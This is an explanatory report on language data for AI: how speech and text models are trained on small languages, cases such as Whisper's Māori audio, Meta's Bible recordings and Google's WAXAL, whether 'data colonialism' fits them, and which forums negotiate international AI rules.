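# Language communities in the global governance of AI: who negotiates, with what leverage, and who is left out

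## What is language data, and who makes international rules for AI?

Language data is the text, recorded speech, translations and labels from which artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn a language. Companies and research groups collect it from websites, books and paid speakers, in well over a thousand languages. A language community is the people who share a language and pass it on. Some critics call the collection of language data "data colonialism", a continuation of the colonial taking of land, labour and resources, while others reject the comparison. Governments negotiate the international rules for AI at the United Nations (UN) and in smaller groupings, with companies present.

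### How a model learns a language

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The model picks up spelling, word order and idiom from the statistics of the text, without anyone entering grammar rules, so the amount of text matters a great deal. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual requirement for a recent model at trillions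 of tokens.

Language data also includes labels. A label is anything a person adds to raw material to show a model what to do with it, such as a transcript of a recording, a translation, a rating of a chatbot's answer, or a tag that names the language of a line of text.

Speech models need both recordings and transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. The team first trained a model on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. Software cut the audio into 25-millisecond slices and hid some of them, and the model had to pick the true content of each hidden slice from a set that also included 100 wrong options from the same recording. Repeating this millions of times teaches a model which sounds tend to go together. The team then added recordings paired with transcripts so that the model could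 learn to turn sounds into letters.

Paired recordings are scarce and expensive, so Meta commissioned some. It planned to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each, through vendors who paid them, and had collected 3,350 hours in 348 languages by the time it published. In the first stage of training, the team also favoured small languages by sampling each language in proportion to the square root of its hours of audio, so a language with a hundred times as much audio as another came up only ten times as often. Repeating a small language's few recordings more often helps, but it adds no new speech.

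One version of the system can attempt a language it wasn't trained on, given a handful of recordings with transcripts, though it does worse than a fully trained model. Still, a developer now needs far less data from any one community than a few years ago.

### Why small languages supply so little text

Most web text reaches AI developers through crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, releases a free crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites looked at 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, and found that developers had used filtered copies of Common Crawl's archive to train at least 64% of them. The crawler prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links. A local news site in a language with few websites will tend to be far from that centre, because there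 are few other sites in its language to link to it.

Developers then have to sort the pages by language, which also puts small languages at a disadvantage. Suppose a big language has a million pages online and a close relative has a hundred. If the sorting software mistakes one page in a thousand of the big language for its relative, the pile for the small language will hold a thousand wrong pages and a hundred right ones. Penedo and colleagues report that, in real data, wrong pages sometimes made up more than 90% of the pile for a small language with a large relative. If the software has no label for a language, developers lose its pages or file them under another language.

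Penedo and colleagues ran 96 of Common Crawl's archives, from 2013 to April 2024, through such a process. About 40% of the documents were in English. They used the rest to build a collection of five billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 combinations had 10,000 documents or more, and 642 had a hundred or fewer. In 70% of all the combinations, over half the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

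The religious slant is partly self-reinforcing. Sorting software learns each language from sample text, which for most small languages is scripture, so the software is best at finding more scripture. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by recruiting more than eighty annotators to label web text in 109 language varieties by hand, offering authorship of the paper to those who labelled 100 documents. It still had to use existing software to preselect the pages, because a volunteer reading random web pages might never find one in a small language.

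### How many languages there are, and how many are online

Ethnologue, the standard catalogue, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), "living" includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, as long as a community still ties its identity to them. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, counts 8,324 spoken or signed languages, of which around 7,000 are still in use.

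Nobody has a firm count of the languages online. The United Nations' *2026 theme* page for International Mother Language Day gives a figure of fewer than a hundred "used in the digital world", while an opinion piece, Undark's *When AI Doesn't Understand You*, cites a UNESCO figure of around 400 that are fully accessible online. Penedo and colleagues found at least some text in over a thousand. These counts use different thresholds. For training a language model, the most useful guide is probably the roughly 200 language-script combinations for which they found 10,000 documents or more, though even 10,000 documents is very little.

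English is the largest language online by every count, but estimates of its share vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5% of websites whose language is known, as of mid-August. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at about 20% of web pages. Part of the gap may arise because OBDILCI counts a multilingual site once per language, and it estimates that sites have 1.6 language versions on average. But if half of all sites had an English version, English would still make up about 31% of versions, so this difference in counting does not explain the whole gap.

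The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German and, according to OBDILCI's figures, a larger share of web pages (3.8% against 2.2%). But among the million most visited sites, German accounts for 6.9% and Hindi for 0.75%.

### Language community, state, ethnic group, Indigenous people

Language communities seldom have a single body that can sign agreements on behalf of all their speakers. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a colonial border split Hausa speakers between British-ruled Nigeria and French-ruled Niger. Both countries' governments can now claim to represent Hausa speakers, but neither represents all of them.

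A language community is also not the same as an ethnic group. The United Nations counts more than 200 million Kiswahili speakers across East, Central and Southern Africa. Most belong to peoples other than the coastal Swahili, and many learned the language at school or at work.

Indigenous peoples are a narrower category still. The UN has no single definition, but in practice it considers whether a people identifies itself as Indigenous and descends from a society that predates colonisers or settlers. They number more than 476 million, about 6.2% of humanity, according to an article in the UN's magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). Telugu speakers are not among them. India's 2011 census counted some 81 million, and they form the majority in two Indian states, yet they have no government of their own at the UN and no claim to the rights that international law reserves for Indigenous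 peoples. They are also short of online text, with Telugu accounting for about 0.6% of web pages in OBDILCI's estimate. Conversely, as Smart and colleagues point out, a people may hold strongly to a language that none of its members speaks fluently.

Even the boundaries of a language can be disputed. Engineers mostly rely on ISO 639-3, an international standard that assigns three-letter codes to languages, and Meta's team started from those codes. When the team had outside speakers check samples in 206 languages, it found wrong codes for 20 of them. Giving a language community any right requires someone to define the community's boundaries, and speakers do not always agree with the code list.

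### Why individual consent and copyright fit badly

Normally, each speaker consents individually by agreeing to a recording and accepting a fee, and no further permission is needed. But a speech model learns the sounds and spellings that all speakers of the language share, not just what is particular to one speaker. Meta's plan required only ten willing people per language, however many others might have objected. Privacy law offers the others little help because it protects information about identifiable people, and Meta had told its speakers to leave personal information out.

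Copyright leaves a different gap. It covers particular works for a limited time and gives the rights to authors or to whoever bought them out. Vocabulary and grammar have no author. A folk tale of unknown age generally has none either, and the rights in a recording of it often go to the broadcaster or university that made it. Where most of the text in a language is a modern Bible translation, the copyright owner is likely to be a publisher or a Bible society. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts in hundreds of languages that researchers once used freely and no longer may. The publisher could refuse that use, but the speakers could not.

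Indigenous peoples have developed an alternative called free, prior and informed consent, in which a community decides through its own institutions, before an action is taken, and can refuse. "Free" means without pressure, and "informed" means that the community knows what the other side intends. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, applies this principle to matters such as relocation and the taking of cultural property. The *UN Chronicle* article calls for the same consent at every stage of AI, from design to revision. It also argues for Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them or made by them.

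The CARE principles turn that claim into guidance for people who handle data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019, partly in answer to an open-data movement that was keen on sharing and had less to say about power. The letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** the people whose data it is should gain from its use.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern the data through their own institutions.
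- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the life of the data, later uses included.

No court enforces CARE, and it was written for peoples who often have a council or an assembly that can answer a request. The 81 million Telugu speakers have no such body. The consultation draft of UNESCO's *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) would nonetheless have all language communities decide on the collection, storage, access and use of their data, but it does not specify who would make the final decision. Refusing a request also disadvantages members who wanted the technology. Keren and colleagues argue that leaving a language unsupported is itself a choice, since oral archives stay unsearchable and younger speakers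 shift towards languages that work on their phones. The point is fair, but it comes from a company with an interest in the answer, and it does not settle who should make the choice.

### What counts as a rule, and what moves a negotiation

International rules for AI vary in how binding they are. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that states or companies accept without being legally bound. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the UN declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples are both soft law.

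A technical standard is a shared specification that engineers follow so that systems work together or so that others can test them. It is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. One standard that already affects language data is robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl's crawler complies with these requests, but speakers can't use the file to protect text in their language on other people's sites. A company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct, which the firm can usually drop later. For example, 16 AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

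States write the treaties and most of the soft law. Their newest forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ideas that explain what anyone gains from such a meeting are easier to see in a dispute over rent.

A landlord wants to raise a tenant's rent to 1,100 a month. The tenant has found a similar flat that would cost 1,000, including moving expenses. That flat is her outside option, meaning what a party gets if the negotiation fails, so she should pay no more than 1,000 to stay. If the landlord's next-best applicant would pay 900, any rent between 900 and 1,000 leaves both sides better off than if they fail to agree. Leverage is the ability to change the other side's decision by making agreement better for them or refusal worse. The tenant has some if she can offer to sign for three years, and more if the other applicant drops out.

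Now suppose that the tenant's bathroom is damp, but the landlord's letter invites her to discuss only the rent and the length of the lease, so the damp never comes up. Before the talks began, the landlord used agenda-setting, which is power over which matters people negotiate, as distinct from power over how they decide them. Language data can be left out of a negotiation in the same way. A company that has already copied the websites in a language also has a good outside option if the speakers refuse to deal, because it can train on the copy.

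## How is language data taken, and is "neo-colonial exploitation" a fair description?

Companies get language data in four main ways. They copy it from the web, reuse recordings that someone made for another purpose, pay people to produce it, or support a local institution that collects it. Speakers have far more say in some of these than in others, so the charge of neo-colonial exploitation has to be assessed separately for each.

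### Copying from the web: Māori and Hawaiian in Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone can download for free. The company's own paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), describes training it on 680,000 hours of audio found on the internet with transcripts attached. About 438,000 of those hours were in English. The team used software to guess the language of each recording and of its transcript. If the two matched, the team used the pair to train the model to transcribe. If they differed but the transcript was in English, the team used the pair to train the model to translate into English. It discarded all other mismatched pairs.

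Software sorted the audio by language, giving estimates of 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, two closely related languages. *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella et al., 2024) reports that the training data contained no Hawaiian text, though some of the Hawaiian speech came with English text. Those recordings could teach the model to produce English, but not to write Hawaiian.

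OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio without asking the speakers. In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that the models' publishers work with Māori on how their data could be used, and retrain Whisper without it. The reply was that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web like everything else, and that only OpenAI had the dataset and could retrain. The reply suggested setting the probability of the Māori language label to zero instead, so that the model would never transcribe into Māori. The model would still keep everything it had learned from the audio. Keoni Mahelona then answered that his side wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and did not want access to it.

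Mahelona works at Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. The station's staff had already made the charge of colonialism in an essay titled *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison quoted its central question in a blog post (Willison, 2023): who gave these companies access to Indigenous data, and who gave them the right to make something from it and then give that away? OpenAI did not respond when a Context reporter put the concerns to the company in 2023 for the article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. The article also quotes Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, who points out that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data.

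Global video platforms require uploaders to sign over certain rights, so the station Te Hiku Media built its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. It trained its first speech model on nearly 400 hours of speech that community members had recorded in a campaign. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data had grown to 5,000 hours by 2024, and that the model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

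OpenAI's figure for Māori, with an improved version of Whisper, was 38.5%, against 4.2% for English. The Māori figure can't be compared directly with Te Hiku's 10%, because the two come from different tests. OpenAI used FLEURS, a test set in which people read out translated Wikipedia sentences, and which the industry uses to measure how well it serves Māori. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) marked the Māori part as they would a student's work. They found four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and mistakes typical of beginners. Te Hiku cares most about the speech of elders born before 1930, and as its model got better at recognising that speech, it got worse on FLEURS.

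### Recordings made for another purpose: the Bible readings

Most small languages have no large stock of captioned video to scrape, so Meta used recordings of the New Testament. Its researchers gathered 1,626 readings in 1,362 languages, about 55,000 hours in all, from the ministry Faith Comes By Hearing and two Bible websites. They had both the audio and the matching text for 1,130 languages (*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023)).

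The people on these recordings knew they were being recorded. According to the description published with *MaSS* (2019), a smaller dataset from the same ministry's website, only native speakers take part, up to 25 per recording, and the producers may add background music after talking to the community. But the speakers were making an audio Bible, so any consent they gave and any payment they received were for recording scripture for listeners in their own language. Agreeing to that does not amount to agreeing to help build a speech recogniser for an American technology company.

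The publishers of the recordings controlled their use. *Building African Voices* (2022), which assembled speech data for African languages, could pass on recordings from one site, open.bible, under an open licence. It could use another site's recordings in Suba, a language spoken around Lake Victoria, for its own experiments, but could not republish them. A Suba-speaking programmer who wanted recordings of other Suba speakers would therefore have had to ask a Bible publisher for them.

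Meta released the resulting models for anyone to download, under a licence that bars commercial use. Researchers elsewhere have used them, but a start-up in Kenya cannot sell a service that runs on them.

### Paying speakers and labellers

Meta's later system, Omnilingual ASR, relied partly on paid recordings. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) describes the terms of another paid collection, which covers nine African languages. Its contributors produced over 601,000 sentences of text and 385,000 recordings. All gave informed consent, and the organisers paid them at or above local rates. Community members are also promised free use of the applications the organisers build.

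In return, the dataset is released under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material if they credit the source. The contributors keep the right to that credit, but have no share of later earnings and no veto over later uses.

Paying local rates protects people from earning less than they would for other work nearby, but it ties the price to labour costs in Nairobi rather than to the data's value to a buyer in California. Contributors are paid for their hours, but nobody pays for the language itself, which their neighbours also speak.

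### Partnerships in which local institutions keep ownership

Google's WAXAL project tried a different arrangement, in which five African organisations collected speech recordings in 27 African languages between January 2021 and March 2024 (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *WAXAL*). For 19 of the languages, speakers described pictures in their own words, which gives more natural speech than reading scripture aloud. These recordings total about 14,100 hours, of which local experts transcribed roughly 2,340. Another 103 people recorded 247 hours in studios for building synthetic voices.

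The African partners led the collection and kept full ownership of the data. All participants gave informed consent for the data to be released under a permissive licence. The transcribers earned well above the local hourly average. The authors' ethics statement covers the consent and privacy of the 5,021 speakers who described pictures, but not their pay.

The University of Ghana owns its recordings but cannot stop Google or Google's competitors from using them. Google and its partners released the recordings under CC BY 4.0, the same licence as Thiomi's, and an owner cannot withdraw that licence from anyone who has a copy and follows the terms. The university can still set conditions for any new recordings it makes.

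The language communities don't own the data either, though its owners are African, which is a real change from Whisper. Makerere University in Uganda collected speech in five languages, the University of Ghana in five, and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, in nine. If the two universities recorded languages of their own regions, as seems likely from the list, then Digital Umuganda owns thousands of hours of speech in languages from outside Rwanda, such as Amharic, Shona and Malagasy.

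In African Next Voices, a similar effort funded by the Gates Foundation, universities and research groups in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa record everyday speech in their countries' languages. *Swivuriso* (2025) is the South African part. Others may build on the recordings. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) uses them to adapt an existing speech model to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, and notes that any use must respect the dataset's licence, the speakers' consent and the conditions of access.

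Such conditions may have little binding force. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a dataset in five Kenyan languages, comes with a request form for users and a ban on surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. But it too is licensed under CC BY 4.0, which permits any use that gives credit, so the ban is probably closer to a request than a rule, though the form at least lets the owners know who has the data. Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, two legal scholars cited in *Swivuriso*, call the general problem "inequitable openness" and have written a different licence to deal with it.

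### What speakers get back

Besides fees, companies offer technology that works in the speaker's language in return for language data. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) used Sahara, a benchmark that combines 30 public datasets into 16 tasks, to test how well this technology works. They gave 13 models a few worked examples of each task and then up to 600 test questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 38.85 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 36.94.

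Those averages are hard to interpret because they mix percentages of right answers with scores for how closely a translation or summary matches a human one, and even good translations score far below 100 on that kind of measure. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 85% of the reading comprehension questions right, but only 22% of the mathematical word problems. No model got more than 21% right when naming the language of a text. That task is the only one that covers all 517 of Sahara's languages, and no other covers more than 29, so for most of them Sahara measures only whether a model can recognise the language.

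These models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do better. The gap with English has persisted, though. *AfroBench* (2023) found it across 64 African languages and on most of 15 tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) found that every model it covered did better in English than it did on average across 14 African languages. On one easy task, sorting texts by topic, Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

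A good dataset can greatly improve speech recognition. Before training on WAXAL, Whisper's average word error rate across the 19 languages was 122%, which is possible because a model can add words that nobody said. In Amharic, half of its output was in the wrong script. After training, Whisper's average fell to 51%, and Google's Gemma 3n went from 98% to 43%. Diack and colleagues had another AI model judge how much of the meaning survived in Gemma's transcripts, and the average score was 0.74 out of 1. That is good enough to get the gist of a conversation but far from adequate for a prescription, where one wrong number or a missing "not" can do harm.

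### The argument that this is colonialism

The thesis of data colonialism comes from several writers who emphasise different parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Companies treat what people say and do as a raw material that is lying around for anyone to collect, much as colonial powers treated inhabited land as empty.
2. They collect it without meaningful consent and turn it into profits that go elsewhere.
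3. The people it came from end up depending on the collectors' products.
4. The collectors and the people they collect from stand roughly where colonisers and colonised once stood.
5. So the collecting continues colonialism by other means.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias did most to establish the first two premises in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They accept that today's data-gathering looks nothing like conquest, but they think it serves the same function, which is to seize a resource on a huge scale and make the seizure seem natural. They also think it happens to everyone, in Texas as well as in Tanzania.

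Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019) is mainly about dependence. Kwet argues, with South Africa as the main example, that American companies control other countries through the software, hardware and networks those countries rely on. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) makes the related argument that corporations have taken the place of governments, and that imported systems fit African problems badly and crowd out local systems.

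Much of the fourth premise comes from *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. They use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and find them in badly paid labelling work and in the testing of new systems on people with little legal protection. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, which Google owns, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. Steven Bird, a computational linguist, applied the argument to language technology in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). Bird argues that researchers who treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take push aside the local people who have authority over that knowledge, and so repeat some of what endangered the languages.

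The term "colonialism" fits the cases above only if they meet most of the premises. Without the fourth, the argument describes how internet companies treat everybody, and "colonialism" is just a strong word for it. If the first two are missing, the argument describes ordinary inequality between rich and poor countries.

### Was the data taken without consent?

Whisper's training data was taken without the speakers' consent. Some speakers may have accepted a video platform's terms of use, but that is not the same as agreeing to let OpenAI train a model on their speech. Meta's Bible recordings are an intermediate case, because the readers consented, but not to AI training. Individual speakers did consent in the paid projects, and in WAXAL and African Next Voices.

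Defenders of scraping can argue that asking everyone is impossible, which is a serious point for a language such as Telugu but a much weaker one for Māori. No one can get permission from every Māori speaker who appears in an online video, and most language communities have no council that could answer for them. People who post in public also know that search engines will copy what they post. But there were Māori organisations that OpenAI could have asked. Te Hiku Media had been collecting Māori speech with permission for years and had already turned down several companies that wanted its data, its chief executive told Context. It would quite possibly have turned down OpenAI too, and the likelihood of refusal is presumably the real obstacle to asking.

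### Does the value leave?

The best objection to the charge of neo-colonial exploitation is that copying data does not deprive its owner of it. A Māori station still has its broadcast after OpenAI copies it, whereas a landowner can no longer farm a field that a settler has fenced off. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) argues that society gains when many users share the same data, because they can all use it at once.

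Open data has helped small languages in this way. Chaparala and colleagues, some of them at the University of Hawai‘i at Hilo, tried Whisper on Hawaiian and got a word error rate of about 22% without extra training. Adding a language model they had trained on 1.5 million words of Hawaiian lowered this to about 20%. With only dozens of hours of transcribed Hawaiian speech, they would have found it far harder to build a comparable system from nothing. *WaxalNet* (2026), by a group with native speakers at Carnegie Mellon University's African campus, builds on WAXAL's recordings in 19 languages. Te Hiku Media itself used open software from Mozilla and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

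The reply is that even though speakers still have the recording, they lose the power to say no, and with it any chance to ask for something in return. Jones and Tonetti's own model partly supports this, since its results come close to ideal when the people whom the data describes own it and sell it to many buyers, and fall short when firms own it. The Te Hiku example can also support either side. The station used outside software that its makers had chosen to give away, but it withholds the speech that community members entrusted to it and doesn't publish even its test set.

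I would not call the paid projects theft, but exploitation is a broader idea. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and gain from it, when one side uses the other's weak position to take an unfair share. A one-off fee at local rates for a permanent licence might qualify. Judging that would require knowing how much the companies that use the recordings earn from them, which is very hard to work out for free models.

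### Does it create dependence?

Dependence is easier to find, even in the friendliest projects. The three models in the WAXAL experiments came from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the Kenyan team worked from NVIDIA's Nemotron. African institutions own the recordings but rely on models from a few American companies to make them useful.

One objection to this view is that neglect is worse. Whisper's error rate was 38.5% for Māori, but 95% for Yoruba and 121% for Shona, even though each of those two languages has many times as many speakers as Māori. On this view, the problem for Shona speakers in 2022 was that OpenAI had collected too little Shona, not too much. Diack and colleagues write that the scarcity of data has left hundreds of millions of people unable to use voice technology in their own languages. A rule that made data harder to collect could prolong their wait.

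I find this objection strong but limited. It shows that staying out of the data doesn't protect a community. It doesn't show that scraping is the only way to include a language, because WAXAL cut error rates in half with the speakers' consent. Duncan and colleagues complain of a "saviour" complex among engineers who want to be first to cover every language and lose sight of what speakers want from the tools. Bird similarly argues that people who already use a larger language for phones and offices may want something different for the language they speak at home.

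Not every community needs a large company to build language technology. According to the Pulitzer Center, Te Hiku Media bought its own AI computer at half price, and its speech model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Whisper model. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes how Te Taka Keegan's team at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice in a local Māori dialect from under eight hours of recordings of one speaker, and kept it from public release. But Te Hiku had three decades of radio archives and a government grant, and few communities have either.

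### Does it continue a colonial hierarchy?

Critics of the thesis object most to the word "neo-colonial", because colonial powers killed, enslaved and expelled people, while building Whisper killed no one. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang warn that the language of decolonisation loses its meaning when people use it for anything other than giving back land and Indigenous life. They were mainly criticising educators, but the warning applies equally well to people who write about datasets.

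Couldry and Mejias would answer that they compare functions, not levels of violence. A simpler answer is that the absence of violence counts against calling data collection "colonialism" but not against calling it "neo-colonial", because the second term describes control without conquest. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, popularised "neo-colonialism" in a 1965 book as a word for the situation of a country that is formally independent while outsiders direct its economy.

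A harder objection is that OpenAI treated all language communities alike. Nearly two-thirds of Whisper's audio was English, and OpenAI scraped that too. If scraping people's speech makes them colonial subjects, then the Americans in those recordings are also colonial subjects. Couldry and Mejias accept this conclusion. I think it weakens their version of the argument, because the comparison with colonialism is much less apt when no particular group is the victim.

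Other writers reply, more convincingly, that equal treatment can have unequal effects when people's circumstances are very different. English speakers got a 4.2% error rate, while Māori speakers got 38.5%. Leoni and colleagues recount how governments and settlers tried for more than 150 years to remove the Māori language from its people. That history is one reason Māori data is scarce and precious, and one reason Māori speakers react differently from Americans when an outside company copies it.

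The Bible recordings have the most direct link to the past, since missionaries created the first writing systems for many languages. Missionary spelling of Hawaiian left out letters for sounds that English lacks. Chaparala and colleagues report that Whisper makes mistakes in much the same places, dropping glottal stops and confusing long vowels with short ones. No one intended the resemblance, and a little more training on Hawaiian would probably remove it.

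Part of the hierarchy is domestic, however. Adebara and colleagues trace much of the shortage of African language data to the language policies of African governments. Nigeria's official language is English, and only three of its 512 Indigenous languages have official recognition, at the regional level. The African Union lists Kiswahili as an official language but runs its website in English and French. These policies have colonial roots, but independent governments have kept them for about sixty years, without technology companies forcing them to.

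### Which cases fit the charge

| Case | Taken without consent | Value leaves | Dependence | Colonial hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Māori and Hawaiian | Yes | Partly: anyone can use the model, but speakers had no chance to bargain | Weak for Māori, stronger for Hawaiian | Yes |
| Meta's Bible recordings | Partly: readers agreed to another use | Partly: free models, but no commercial use | Yes, for languages with no other model | Yes, through missionary sources |
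| Paid speakers (Omnilingual ASR, Thiomi) | No, for individuals | Partly: one fee, no later share | Likely | Partly: buyers set the terms for Omnilingual ASR |
| WAXAL | No | Partly: open to all, including Google | Yes, on foreign models | Weak: African partners led and own the data |
| African Next Voices | No | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, on foreign models | Weak: African institutions run it, with foreign money |

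"Neo-colonial exploitation" is a fair description of what happened to Māori speech in Whisper, and a defensible one for the Bible recordings. It is wrong, or at least far too strong, for WAXAL and African Next Voices, because people agreed, local institutions led the work, and their own engineers can use the results. Consent forms do not reduce the dependence on a few foreign companies for the models themselves, which both projects share with Whisper.

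## Who sits in the negotiations, and who does not?

Estonian has about 1.1 million speakers, and Estonia has a vote in the UN General Assembly. Its ambassador also co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Telugu has about 81 million speakers in India alone, but they share India's one vote with the speakers of several hundred other languages. Across the UN and other international forums on AI, governments make most of the decisions, companies and campaign groups get some access, and no forum reserves a seat for a language community.

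### The forums and their rules

| Forum | Who attends and speaks | Who drafts | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states; observers such as the European Union speak but don't vote | Diplomats, often led by two ambassadors | Member states, one vote each | No, apart from internal matters such as budgets and appointments |
| Global Dialogue | All member states, plus companies, researchers and civil society | Two co-chairs, who write a summary | Nobody, as there is no vote | No |
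| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | The experts | The experts, on their report; the General Assembly appoints them | No |
| UN working group on data governance | 27 states and 27 non-state members; observers may contribute | The members, with the chair and a secretariat | All 54 members, by consensus | No, it makes recommendations |
| AI summits | Whoever the host government invites | Mainly the host | Each state or company, by signing or not | No |
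| G7 | Seven governments and the EU, plus guests | Officials of the members | The members, by consensus | No |
| OECD | Member states, most of them rich; business, unions and civil society advise | Committees of officials, with outside experts | Member states, by consensus | Its AI principles do not |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The organisation's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated; companies and civil society observed | The negotiating governments | The negotiating governments | Yes, for those that ratify |
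| Technical standards bodies | Experts, many of them from companies | The same experts | National standards institutes at ISO; participants, by rough consensus, at the Internet Engineering Task Force | Only if a law or contract requires the standard |

Only the Council of Europe convention is binding law, and companies and civil-society groups had little part in writing it. In January 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that only potential parties to the convention could join, reportedly at the request of the United States. Companies and civil-society groups could still attend the full sessions as observers.

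Diplomats at the General Assembly also draft mostly in private. In *Global Goals, Local Realities*, the environmental scientist Rahimi-Midani (2025) describes a small circle of negotiators who may ask for written comments but don't have to use them.

The AI summits have no fixed membership. Britain hosted the first in 2023, followed by South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. Switzerland is to host the next in 2027. Each host can highlight its own priorities, as the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil points out. A government that cares about small languages could therefore do a lot for them in its year as host, but the next host could drop the subject. The G7's guests have no permanent place either. France, which held the presidency in 2026, brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, according to the American think tank Brookings (2026).

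Some standards bodies are much easier to enter. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the robots.txt standard, lets anyone join its mailing lists and argue. ISO works through national institutes, but its three-letter language codes are an exception. Anyone can request a new code or a correction by sending a form to SIL, a Christian organisation that administers the list and decides on requests. For speakers whose language is listed under a neighbouring language's name, that form may do more good than a speech in Geneva, but it gives them no say over what data developers then collect.

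### The first Global Dialogue

States created the Global Dialogue partly because groups like the G7 exclude most countries. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, and developing countries are full participants rather than observers. Brookings describes it as the first international meeting on AI to bring every UN member state together with companies and civil society.

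All 193 UN member states could have attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but at least 30 did not. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries. Their summary also gives totals of more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

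At a meeting on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, Tammsaar had given lower figures of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants, according to Global Network Initiative's account of the meeting, *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). These were most likely an early tally, since the co-chairs had not yet published their summary. But an early tally would not explain why Tammsaar also mentioned 1,800 "entities", well above the thousand or so organisations in the summary. That number may have included ministries and UN agencies.

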